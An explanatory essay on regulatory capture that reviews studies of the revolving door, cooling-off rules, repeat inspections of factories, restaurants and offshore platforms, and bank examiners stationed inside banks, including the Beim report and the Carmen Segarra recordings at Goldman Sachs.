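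None of this proves that anybody made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. Examiners may simply avoid annoying people whom they will soon ask for a job. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) uses a formal model to show why a firm may prefer job offers to bribes. Unlike a secret bribe, a public hire shows officials still in office that the firm rewards leniency.

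The patent study does not establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, because the law firms may have wanted only the examiners' experience. The consequences for the public are much the same either way. Some applicants more easily obtained patents, which let them exclude competitors, because of who represented them.

### The case for being tough

An official who wants a private job may have good reason to be strict. The expertise hypothesis holds that employers pay for skill and knowledge of the rules, which an official can best display by winning difficult cases. The favour-seeking hypothesis holds instead that employers reward leniency.

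deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two hypotheses on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Because 93% of the cases ended in settlement, winning or settling said little about effort. The study instead measured the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

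In cases that included damages, lawyers who later joined law firms obtained larger sums than their colleagues, but they did not differ on the other two measures. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, who might be expected to be most tempted to go easy. Compared with lawyers who joined the median firm on this scale, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile obtained 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favour-seeking, as some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

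The study covers only cases that the SEC filed. An official who wanted to help a firm might do better to drop the matter before then, and the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*. His group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. An indirect check by deHaan and colleagues partly answers the objection. They looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have avoided filing, and found no extra leniency.

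An article in ProMarket raises another difficulty for the expertise hypothesis. Law firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders need much the same skills that SEC lawyers have, and the work can be extremely lucrative. Yet SEC lawyers do not move to these firms. If employers hired SEC lawyers for their expertise alone, at least some of these firms should be trying to recruit them.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 35,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators to test two explanations for why banks hire regulators. If banks reward leniency, fewer regulators should leave for private jobs when enforcement is strict. If banks reward knowledge of the rules, more people should join the agencies in strict periods to learn them, and more should leave to take private jobs that reward that knowledge. In states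 and years with more severe enforcement actions, more people joined the agencies and slightly more left, as the second explanation predicts.

Lucca and colleagues call this "regulatory schooling". Its drawback is that officials who profit from mastering complicated rules have a reason to make the rules complicated. Lucca and colleagues also reasonably call their own evidence "naïve". Banks under pressure from regulators need people who understand regulation, so departures could rise in strict periods even if each examiner had been going easy on a particular bank.

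### How both results can hold

The patent study compares how the same examiner treats different firms, while the SEC study compares different lawyers and the banking study compares states and years. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. For example, a lawyer who will later leave the SEC might usually win $12 million but settle for $9 million when the opponent is a possible employer, while a colleague who will stay wins $10 million every time. If a fifth of the first lawyer's cases involve possible employers, that lawyer averages $11.4 million and looks tougher overall than the colleague, despite having done favours for possible employers.

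Something similar seems to happen among credit-rating analysts, whose grades investors use to judge the risk of a bond. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a study by Elisabeth Kempf of 245 analysts at Moody's. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts than lenient ones, but leniency towards a particular bank raised an analyst's chance of a job there. Similarly, excluding patents granted to future and prospective employers, patent examiners who left had granted patents with 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. They seem to have been good examiners except when the applicant was a firm they might want to work for.

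Studies that compare people also disagree. Miller and Curry (2026) found that federal prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient to corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. deHaan and colleagues had found roughly the opposite among SEC lawyers.

All these studies infer who wanted to leave from who eventually did. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) observed the incentive while officials were still in office. American law bars senior officials, for one year after they leave, from contacting their former agency to influence it, and defines seniority by basic pay. In federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, staff at 35 agencies clustered just below the salary that triggers the ban, partly by giving up promotions. The SEC's staff were exempt until 2013 and clustered only after the exemption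 ended.

In the 2023 version of the study, 31% of staff at the affected agencies responded in this way, giving up 15% of their potential pay. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) reports later estimates of 49% and 7.4%. The figures evidently depend on the method, but the clustering is strong evidence that officials value the option to leave. The evidence that this makes them lenient is weaker. The affected agencies issue fewer rules, which also cost less to obey, but these agencies differ from others in many other ways. Kalmenovitz and colleagues adjust for several of these differences and acknowledge that others may remain.

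### From industry into government

A different concern is that officials who come from industry may still see problems as their old employers do, even if they want nothing more from them. The evidence is thin and mixed. In early research on the Federal Communications Commission, which Emery and Faccio summarise, William Gormley found that the arrival of officials from broadcasting was associated with decisions more favourable to broadcasters. Jeffrey Cohen later found that commissioners' industry background did little to explain their votes. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers hired from private law firms and their colleagues, though in a smaller sample.

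Looser connections, which Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied in the SEC's reviews of company filings, may also matter. In the McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, they suggest that professional loyalties may last longer and reach further than current restrictions account for. An agency could keep a new recruit away from a former employer's files, but it would have trouble identifying every firm where the recruit has old colleagues.

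### Cooling-off periods

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not lobby their old agency or, under stricter rules, work for firms they oversaw. U.S. federal law also bars former officials from representing private clients in matters they handled, and requires current officials to step aside from some decisions while they negotiate for a job (Open Casebook, *Revolving Doors*). Presidents have sometimes added ethics pledges, but Shaw (2026) reports in *Revolving Door* that President Trump has issued none in his current term and that former White House staff are already lobbying the agencies they left.

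These rules do little to prevent the leniency found in the patent study. Junior examiners earn far too little for the one-year ban on senior officials to apply. Stepping aside during job negotiations would not help much either, because examiners also favoured neighbouring firms that never hired them.

Longer or wider bans might do more, and some evidence suggests that bans work. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) found that 38% of state insurance commissioners later worked in the industry, and that they had been more lenient about insurers' financial soundness. Oversight was stricter where state law restricted such moves. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Brancaccio and Kang of officials who issue municipal bonds. After states limited these officials' later employment, the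 bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence. But an earlier study by Law and Long found that restrictions on utility regulators had limited effects on electricity prices.

A waiting period may be better at limiting what former officials do for their new employers. Emery and Faccio found that firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing an official who had left an agency within the previous two years, but found no increase when the official had left earlier. The contracts were also more than twice as likely to be renegotiated after such appointments, which is usually a bad sign for taxpayers.

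The main drawback of restrictions is that good candidates may not apply. Fisman and colleagues measured this effect among American state legislators by comparing states that adopted revolving-door laws at different times. The number of new candidates fell by about 15%, and moderates were especially likely to stay away. The share of candidates who stood unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. The effect on patent examiners may differ, since they don't have to win elections, but agencies already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that about 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Government AI safety institutes face the same trade-off, because they compete for staff with the companies they test.

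Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that the existing federal ban has a much smaller effect on recruitment. In their model, abolishing it would raise recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Both figures come from simulated choices, not an actual change in the law, so they are weak evidence of what a much stricter ban would do. Heyes (2000), in *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Complexity*, argues on theoretical grounds that cooling-off periods often do more harm than good, and proposes capping the fees that former regulators can charge for advice. De Chiara and Schwarz usually favor deciding whether officials can join a firm based on what they reported about it, rather than banning everyone.

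The patent office might be able to reduce the temptation without restricting anyone's career by withholding the law firm's name, which examiners now see on the cover sheet, until they have decided. This would be harder than it sounds because applicants may ask to discuss a case by telephone or in person, and those conversations may be useful. But the office could try it in a few art units and compare their grant rates with those of other units.

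## Inspectors who return to the same site

Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might hire them, but inspectors can become less effective just by returning to the same site, even with no prospect of a job there. At factories that make medical devices for the American market, the risk of a product recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

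Repeated visits could have this effect in three ways. Inspectors may come to like the people they meet and overlook faults for their sake. They may habitually check the places where they found problems last time and skip the rest. Or managers may learn what a particular inspector looks for and neglect everything else. Only goodwill resembles capture, and Carpenter and Moss's definition would exclude even that unless the firm had deliberately cultivated it. All three make the public less safe, but they need different remedies.

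### Medical device recalls

When a returning inspector reports fewer violations, the factory may have improved or the inspector may have looked less carefully, and the number of violations alone is not enough to tell which. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, therefore counted recalls after the inspections. In a recall, a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a device already on the market. Serious defects tend to be discovered regardless of what the inspector wrote down, and Ball argues in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are hard to manipulate.

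The data cover 4,767 inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. The statistical model estimates how each factor changes the chance of a recall at any given moment, controlling for the firm, its products and its recent recalls. Plants with good inspection results generally had fewer recalls afterwards. But the results became unreliable predictors of recalls as the investigator gained experience with the plant, and the risk of a recall rose with that experience regardless of the result.

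Ball and colleagues found no sign that the FDA sent the same investigators back to the most troubled plants. Neither a plant's recent recalls nor its last inspection result predicted how often its investigator had been there before. The effect was much the same when they allowed for differences between investigators. The figure for the third visit is less certain than the figure for the second, because the data contain 1,285 second visits and only 171 third visits.

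Returning investigators were probably missing problems, since recalls rose but these investigators were no more likely than newcomers to conclude that a plant needed official action. If recalls had risen because investigators who know a plant well uncover defects that newcomers miss, returning investigators should also have reported more serious problems.

### New inspectors in Florida's restaurants

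Restaurant inspections give more direct evidence of what changes when an inspector returns to a site. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) covers 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors.

The violation count jumped whenever a new inspector arrived and fell again on that inspector's second visit. If restaurants had simply cleaned up after a bad report, the next new inspector would have found fewer violations too. Some of the improvement did last. After allowing for general trends, Jin and Lee found that critical violations declined slightly from one new inspector to the next. The state was not causing the gap between new and returning inspectors by sending new ones to the dirtiest restaurants. The gap remained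 when Jin and Lee relied on changes of inspector that followed local retirements and hiring, which no restaurant could control.

To separate the inspector's attention from the restaurant's adaptation, they used an equation that can be simplified to:

log *V* = β*N* + *s* + γ(*s* − *s*′) + other factors

*V* is the expected number of violations. *N* is 1 if the inspector is new to the restaurant and 0 otherwise. The current inspector's strictness is *s*, which Jin and Lee estimate from that inspector's visits to all restaurants, and the previous inspector's is *s*′. If restaurants prepare for the inspector they know, a stricter newcomer will find violations they didn't prepare for, and γ will be positive. β measures how many more violations newcomers find apart from this effect, presumably because they look harder.

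Adaptation had little effect. A newcomer who was 65% stricter than the last inspector found only 1.9% more critical violations than they would have if the restaurant had expected them, and there was no such increase in the two less serious categories. Attention had a much larger effect. Newcomers reported 13% to 18% more violations than an equally strict inspector on a second visit, about half to two-thirds of the original gap. Restaurants might still have tailored their efforts to particular items within each category, so Jin and Lee also examined four common items separately. Newcomers reported 4% to 17% more violations on each.

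Jin and Lee rule out capture because restaurants had little to gain from it. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch decided the fines. A restaurant willing to pay a bribe would also have offered it on the first visit. This is a good argument against bribery but not against goodwill, which costs the restaurant nothing and grows only after people have met. An inspector who ignores a dirty shelf because the owner is pleasant would look the same in the equation as one who had stopped paying attention.

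### Offshore inspectors, alone and in teams

Goodwill was a more obvious danger in the offshore oil industry. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service, an agency of the Interior Department, was responsible for inspecting rigs and platforms there. In *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) describe the investigations that followed. The department's inspector general found that companies had offered inspectors gifts and jobs, and that platform workers tried to talk them out of reporting violations with remarks such as "there goes my bonus". A national commission described an inspector who was negotiating for a job with a company while inspecting its platforms.

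Personal ties were common too. One inspector landed on a platform, found that the company had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer, and refused to do the inspection while his brother was there. In 2011 the agency's successor told its Gulf staff to withdraw from dealings with companies where they had worked or had relatives. About 30% of district employees withdrew from dealings with at least one company, according to a news report cited in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), an earlier version of the same study.

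None of this proves that friendly inspectors caused the disaster, or that most inspectors gave way to pressure. Muehlenbachs and colleagues looked for evidence of pressure by checking whether inspectors were stricter when a colleague was present. Simply comparing larger and smaller teams could mislead, because the agency may have sent larger teams to platforms where it expected trouble. They therefore used changes in team size that were caused by the weather and unrelated to the platforms visited. Inspectors travelled by helicopter, and when high winds closed part of a district, those due to go there joined colleagues flying elsewhere.

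The main sample consists of 2,008 inspections of production platforms off Texas from October 2003 to September 2010. An additional inspector led to 0.252 more facility shut-ins per inspection. A facility shut-in is an order to stop all production, and can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day. Inspectors working alone issued only 0.021 per inspection, so the increase is very large, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.02 to 0.48 based on the standard error.

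Larger teams issued significantly more of only the costliest sanction, which suggests that inspectors find it easier to stand firm with a colleague beside them. If larger teams had simply seen more, they should have issued more sanctions of every kind. This is weak evidence, however, because the estimates for lesser sanctions were also positive and may have missed significance only because they were imprecise. Team members also divide the work, with one reading the paperwork while another tests the safety devices.

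In the earlier version, Muehlenbachs and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity itself. In October 2003 the agency closed its inspection office at Corpus Christi, and inspectors based at Lake Jackson took over its platforms. Across the combined district, the average number of visits an inspector had made to the same platform in the previous five years fell by 0.88, relative to the rest of the Gulf. Orders to shut down a faulty piece of equipment rose by 0.23 per inspection, from about 0.38, which suggests that inspectors were stricter on platforms they knew less well. But in the year-by-year estimates the increase is significant only in 2009 and 2010, long after the office closed, and the 2015 revision omits this analysis.

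Nobody has shown that the stricter inspections made the platforms safer. Larger teams had no statistically significant effect on reported spills, injuries and other incidents over the following year, but these incidents are so rare that the sample is too small to rule out a benefit. The evidence on familiarity is inconsistent. One table in the earlier version shows slightly fewer incidents after the office closed, while the introduction reports no significant effect.

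### Goodwill or habit?

The timing of the change in Florida fits habit better than friendship. Friendships usually take a while to form, but the restaurant inspectors changed almost at once. The number of critical violations that an inspector reported fell by about 0.29 between the first visit and the second, and by only 0.013 between the second and the third. Inspectors' attention also declined in ways that relationships could not explain. Those who had done 30 inspections or fewer reported 18% to 27% more violations than their more experienced colleagues, and all inspectors reported fewer as the day went on.

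The medical device data are also hard to explain by goodwill. The risk of a recall rose when the same investigator made consecutive visits, but not when a colleague had inspected the plant in between. Investigators who like a plant's managers will not stop liking them because a colleague has visited, but the colleague's visit could break a habit by drawing attention to something new. Managers would also find it harder to prepare for one person, and Siemsen suggests that familiarity with a repeat investigator may allow a plant to relax its standards. Only 423 of the 1,570 repeat visits followed a colleague's, so this result needs confirmation.

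Goodwill probably matters more in some settings than in others. In a survey by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, cited by Muehlenbachs and colleagues, nursing home inspectors who identified with the industry were more likely to give homes good ratings. An inspector on an oil platform may face a worker pleading for a job, with nearly a million dollars a day at stake. Much less is usually at stake in a restaurant inspection. Researchers have disagreed about the cause even in restaurants. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite a 2011 version of Jin and Lee's research as evidence of collusion, but the 2018 revision rules out capture.

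### Protection without capture

Carpenter argued against Stigler that an unbiased regulator may rationally trust older firms more, and the same reasoning applies to inspectors who return to the same site. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), he models a regulator that learns about new products from evidence and cannot easily reverse an approval. The regulator waits until it is confident enough to approve a product, which takes less time with a firm it already knows.

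Suppose the regulator immediately approves any product it thinks is at least 90% likely to be sound. An established firm has submitted 20 products, all sound, and a newcomer has submitted one, also sound. If the regulator began with no opinion about either firm, a standard formula for the chance that a firm's next product is sound is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* of its *n* earlier products were sound. The chance is 21/22 (about 95%) for the established firm and 2/3 (about 67%) for the newcomer. The newcomer has to wait, although both records are perfect and nobody has lobbied.

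The same reasoning could justify lighter inspections of familiar sites, since inspectors with limited time should spend it where they expect problems. But if returning to a site mainly taught inspectors about it, their judgements should become more accurate with each visit. The device investigators' findings instead became a worse guide to future recalls. Carpenter's argument explains well why an agency trusts a firm with a long record, but not why an individual investigator would become worse at judging a plant.

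### Rotation and the knowledge it loses

The obvious remedy is to send a different inspector each time. INFORMS, the professional society that published the device study, estimates in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That is $8,000 per recall prevented, which is very cheap if return visits cause the extra recalls. Ball believes the FDA has enough investigators to avoid ever sending the same one to a plant twice.

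Jin and Lee simulated rotation in Florida by assigning inspectors at random within each district. The share of visits by inspectors new to the site rose from 27% to over 80%, and reported violations rose by 11% to 18%. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have raised reported violations 12 to 17 times as much as rotation did. Training is unlikely to achieve this, and the strictest inspector is not necessarily the most accurate.

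Rotation has drawbacks beyond the travel budget. The FDA acknowledges that growing travel demands can limit how many inspections it carries out each year. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that Congress's audit office has linked travel and workload to the loss of FDA investigators. If rotation drives more of them to resign, the agency will lose their general skill as well as their knowledge of particular plants.

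That knowledge can be valuable, since an inspector who has visited a platform before may know its weak points and history of violations. Better records would preserve some of it. A new restaurant inspector in Florida could read the previous report, but it was mostly a list of 55 items marked yes or no, with nothing about the layout of the building. An agency could also let inspectors return only after a colleague has inspected the site in between. The Minerals Management Service tried to avoid sending the same inspector to a platform two years in a row.

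Agencies could also pair a newcomer with an inspector who knows the site. This keeps the existing knowledge and adds a fresh perspective, but it takes twice as many inspectors. For offshore sites, the extra helicopter seat alone costs about as much as an inspector's starting salary.

Rotating inspectors has the fewest drawbacks where a competent inspector can judge an unfamiliar site in a day, as in a restaurant. A large bank or a nuclear power plant may take months to understand, which is one reason American regulators keep examiners and inspectors there full time.

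## Bank examiners stationed inside banks

American regulators have long stationed examiners year-round in the offices of the largest banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional arm of the central bank that oversees much of Wall Street, said in a 2014 statement that it had a team of 12 to 40 people for each of the biggest firms it supervised. These examiners question managers and test whether the bank can measure and control its risks. Some study how the bank makes its money, while others specialise in one kind of risk, such as bad loans or breaches of the law.

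### Supervision in private

Resident examiners often judge a bank against official guidance. Unlike a banking rule, guidance lacks the force of law, and an agency can issue it without public comment. If examiners find a weakness, they usually tell the bank privately to correct it, and the rating they give the bank is also confidential. They may discuss a finding with their superiors and the bank for months before settling its wording.

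Examiners' findings are kept secret for good reason, since news that a regulator doubts a bank could start a run on it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing the final wording with the first draft. An examiner who is too harsh will hear complaints from the bank, and perhaps from a superior, while one who is too lenient may hear no criticism until the bank fails. The public is absent from these discussions between examiners and banks because it does not know they are happening, which is a greater handicap than the usual difficulty of organising.

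### The Beim report

In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Beim worked with a team of eight senior staff, interviewed dozens of employees and could ask anyone anything. The report was to remain secret, so people had little reason to hold back.

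Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers weakened findings by seeking consensus through many layers of review. Some of the staff who managed relations with a bank acted as gatekeepers and protected it from their own colleagues. Some employees thought that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused. The official inquiry into the crisis made the report public in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

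In 1997, Beim had himself recommended closer contact with banks, advising the New York Fed to monitor them continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. In 2009, he proposed that the New York Fed hire experts who would speak up and that its managers reward subordinates for disagreeing with them. He did not propose ending continuous monitoring.

Interviews held just after a disaster are imperfect evidence, because people know the outcome and may want to blame somebody else. Fear of the boss is also common in organisations that aren't regulators, and it explains slow decisions better than decisions that favour banks. Layers of review can still benefit banks, even when no reviewer favours them, if reviewers remove criticisms more often than they add them. If a finding must pass four reviewers and each has an 80% chance of leaving it at full strength, only about 41% of findings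 will survive intact (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed was recruiting the kind of expert Beim had recommended when it hired Carmen Segarra in October 2011. She was a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules. The Fed placed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months. Worried by what she saw, she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in 2014.

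Some of the recordings concern a January 2012 deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. European regulators wanted banks to hold more capital to absorb losses. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them, which reduced the capital that Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's consent. A Goldman executive told the team that the clause was only for the firm's benefit, and the examiners dropped the matter. Afterwards one of them worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although the law obliges banks to answer the New York Fed's questions.

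That worry is to be expected of people who depend on a firm for information and will see its staff again the next day. But the main restraint on Silva was an instruction from the New York Fed's chief lawyer not to claim powers that the agency lacked. Silva was not fond of Goldman either. He told his team how disappointed he had been in 2008, when its executives at first refused to help rescue the bank Lehman Brothers.

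Segarra's dismissal followed a different dispute. She had spent nearly seven months examining whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and concluded that it did not. One Goldman executive had told examiners that the bank had no single policy, and another that it had no definition of a conflict. Silva then found a section on conflicts in the code of conduct on Goldman's website, and the New York Fed's lawyers decided that this was a policy. Two compliance experts whom ProPublica consulted thought the code fell short of the official guidance.

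Silva asked Segarra to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. About a week later Silva fired her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed her solely for her performance. It said that she had never been an examiner before, that senior staff had taken her concerns seriously, and that she had demanded $7 million to settle. ProPublica found that the recordings partly supported complaints about her manner, since she sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses. The New York Fed also defended its "checks and balances", a multi-step process for reviewing examiners' conclusions. This process is a sensible precaution against mistakes,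 but it closely resembles what Beim had criticised.

Segarra sued under a federal law that protects employees who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the case in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014) because the phrase does not cover advisory guidance, which was all she had accused Goldman of breaching. The judge also held that refusing to change a finding does not count as providing information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected her appeal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015). Neither court decided why the New York Fed had fired her. Much of an examiner's work consists of comparing banks with guidance, and under the ruling this law does not protect examiners when they report a bank for falling short of it.

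The recordings come from one side of a lawsuit and concern one team at one bank. They support Beim's account of how findings are weakened, because Silva and Segarra agreed that Goldman's arrangements were poor but disagreed about how bluntly to say so. They do not establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. ProPublica reported no evidence that Goldman had asked for Segarra's removal. Making the recordings public had some effect. Goldman changed its conflicts policy, and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials, according to the news series *Fed Tapes*.

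### Identity, status and relationships

Cultural capture is one possible explanation for such deference. Kwak describes three ways it can happen and supports each with experiments on people who were not regulators.

The first route is group identification. People trust members of their own group more, even when the group was formed at random. In one study, the Swiss army randomly assigned officers in training to platoons, and the officers trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Bank examiners and bankers often have similar training, and many people have worked as both. Before 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do that. When officials setting up the new consumer bureau visited a large bank that year, an employee of the bank's regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook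 the employee for one of the visiting officials.

A second influence on examiners is status. People defer to those of high standing even on matters where the standing is irrelevant. In one experiment, some players received a "star", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz but effectively at random. Other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Before 2008 bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel laureates in economics supported their faith in free markets. When an examiner could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model, the bankers' status could influence whether the examiner believed them.

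The third is relationships, since people dislike harming those they see regularly. In one study, supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of colleagues who could watch them from behind, but only if their shifts often overlapped. Resident examiners likewise see the same bank staff regularly. Industry also has far more opportunity than other groups do to form relationships with an agency's leaders. Early in 2011, the head of the agency that regulates derivatives estimated that more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings on the new financial rules had been with large institutions or corporations.

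The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog* argues that some cultural capture is unavoidable because markets change so quickly that supervisors and bankers have to pool their expertise. The Federal Reserve also needs the big banks to carry out monetary policy and to take over failing rivals in a crisis.

### Telling influence from agreement

In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak admits that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology. Many pre-2008 officials believed in light regulation long before they met any bankers, and presidents appointed some of them for that reason. Kwak doubts that anyone could run the experiments on real policy needed to tell the two apart.

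Partial tests are possible, though. If examiners agree with a bank because its arguments are good, they should still agree when a stranger puts the same arguments to them in writing. If relationships matter, examiners randomly assigned to a bank should grow more lenient than colleagues who read the same files elsewhere, and the difference should fade after they leave the bank. Any effect of status should be strongest where the evidence is hardest to understand. Leniency alone would not settle the question, since the bank may deserve it. As with the medical device factories, researchers would also need to check whether worse results follow.

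The motives in a single case, such as Silva's, are hard to judge. He told his team that he had vomited during the panic of September 2008, when nobody in the room knew what to do, and that he might be too close to that moment. An official with that memory may go easy on a large bank because he fears for the financial system, even if he doesn't identify with its bankers.

### The same bank under two examiners

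Regulators are usually hard to compare because banks can choose between them. A bank may operate under a national or a state charter, and each comes with different supervisors. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after its previous regulators had begun to examine its business more closely.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found a group of banks that could not choose their next examiner. Under a law of 1994, many banks with state charters have a federal examination and a state examination in turn, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that each bank received between 1996 and 2010. Examiners rate capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and combine them into an overall score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In simplified form, the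 comparison is:

*R* = *a* + σ*F* + *e*

*R* is the bank's rating, *a* is the bank's average rating under state examiners, and *F* is 1 when the examiner is federal and 0 when the examiner is from the state. *e* covers everything else that affects the rating, including changes in the bank's health. Because the schedule determines which examiner comes next, *e* should not differ systematically between federal and state visits, and σ measures the difference between federal and state examiners' ratings.

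Federal examiners were stricter. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the more serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The average gap between federal and state ratings was about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating, and it was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

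Banks whose federal ratings had been harsher than their state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual were also 40% more likely to become problem banks later. State examiners had probably been slow to act, though the banks on which federal and state examiners disagreed may have differed in other ways.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the local economy was the most important reason for the gap between federal and state examiners. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State officials apparently did not want to close banks or restrict lending when jobs were scarce. Resources mattered too, since states that spent more on training had stricter examiners. Measures of corruption in state government did not explain the gap. The revolving door did not explain it either, because states whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were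 stricter.

That last result does not fully rule out the revolving door as a cause of leniency. Agarwal and colleagues use the share of examiners who moved into finance to measure both the temptation of a job there and the quality of the staff, and good examiners may both get more offers and find more problems. A statewide average would also miss favours to a particular employer, like those the patent study found. State examiners were more lenient towards large banks too, but although these banks pay higher fees to the state, they also employ more people and are harder to understand.

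Cultural capture is harder to test with these data. An examiner who identifies with local bankers and one who worries about local jobs would both go easy on a local bank. The link with unemployment favours the second explanation, since recessions are unlikely to make examiners identify more closely with bankers. Leniency intended to protect jobs would probably not meet the strict definition of capture. The average bank in the study was also small, with assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996, and examiners visited periodically rather than working on site. The results therefore show that an examiner's employer matters, but not how working inside a large bank for years affects an examiner.

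### What happens when supervision weakens

Even deferential supervisors may do a lot of good. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, measured the benefit by comparing banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. Each of the twelve districts gives special attention to its largest banks, and a bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank ninth in another. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, the five largest banks in a district received 15% to 50% more hours of supervision than banks of similar size outside the top five in their own districts.

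Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones elsewhere. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. The three researchers were Federal Reserve economists evaluating their own institution, and being a leading bank in a region may encourage caution for other reasons. Still, the link between more supervisory hours and lower risk is evidence against the idea that close contact simply turns supervisors into the banks' allies.

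In the 1980s, the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders) had to move its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department left rather than relocate. Two field agents remained to watch almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. In 1986 the national regulator sent 250 staff from other districts to carry out examinations for six weeks.

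*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared these lenders with others under the same rules in districts that had kept their staff. Those left almost unsupervised grew faster, made riskier loans and relied more on low-quality capital. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost more because regulators took longer to close them. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), found that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived. This is strong evidence that supervision is much better than almost none, so any capture of these supervisors was weak in Moss and Carpenter's terms. The evidence does not show whether examiners should sit inside the bank.

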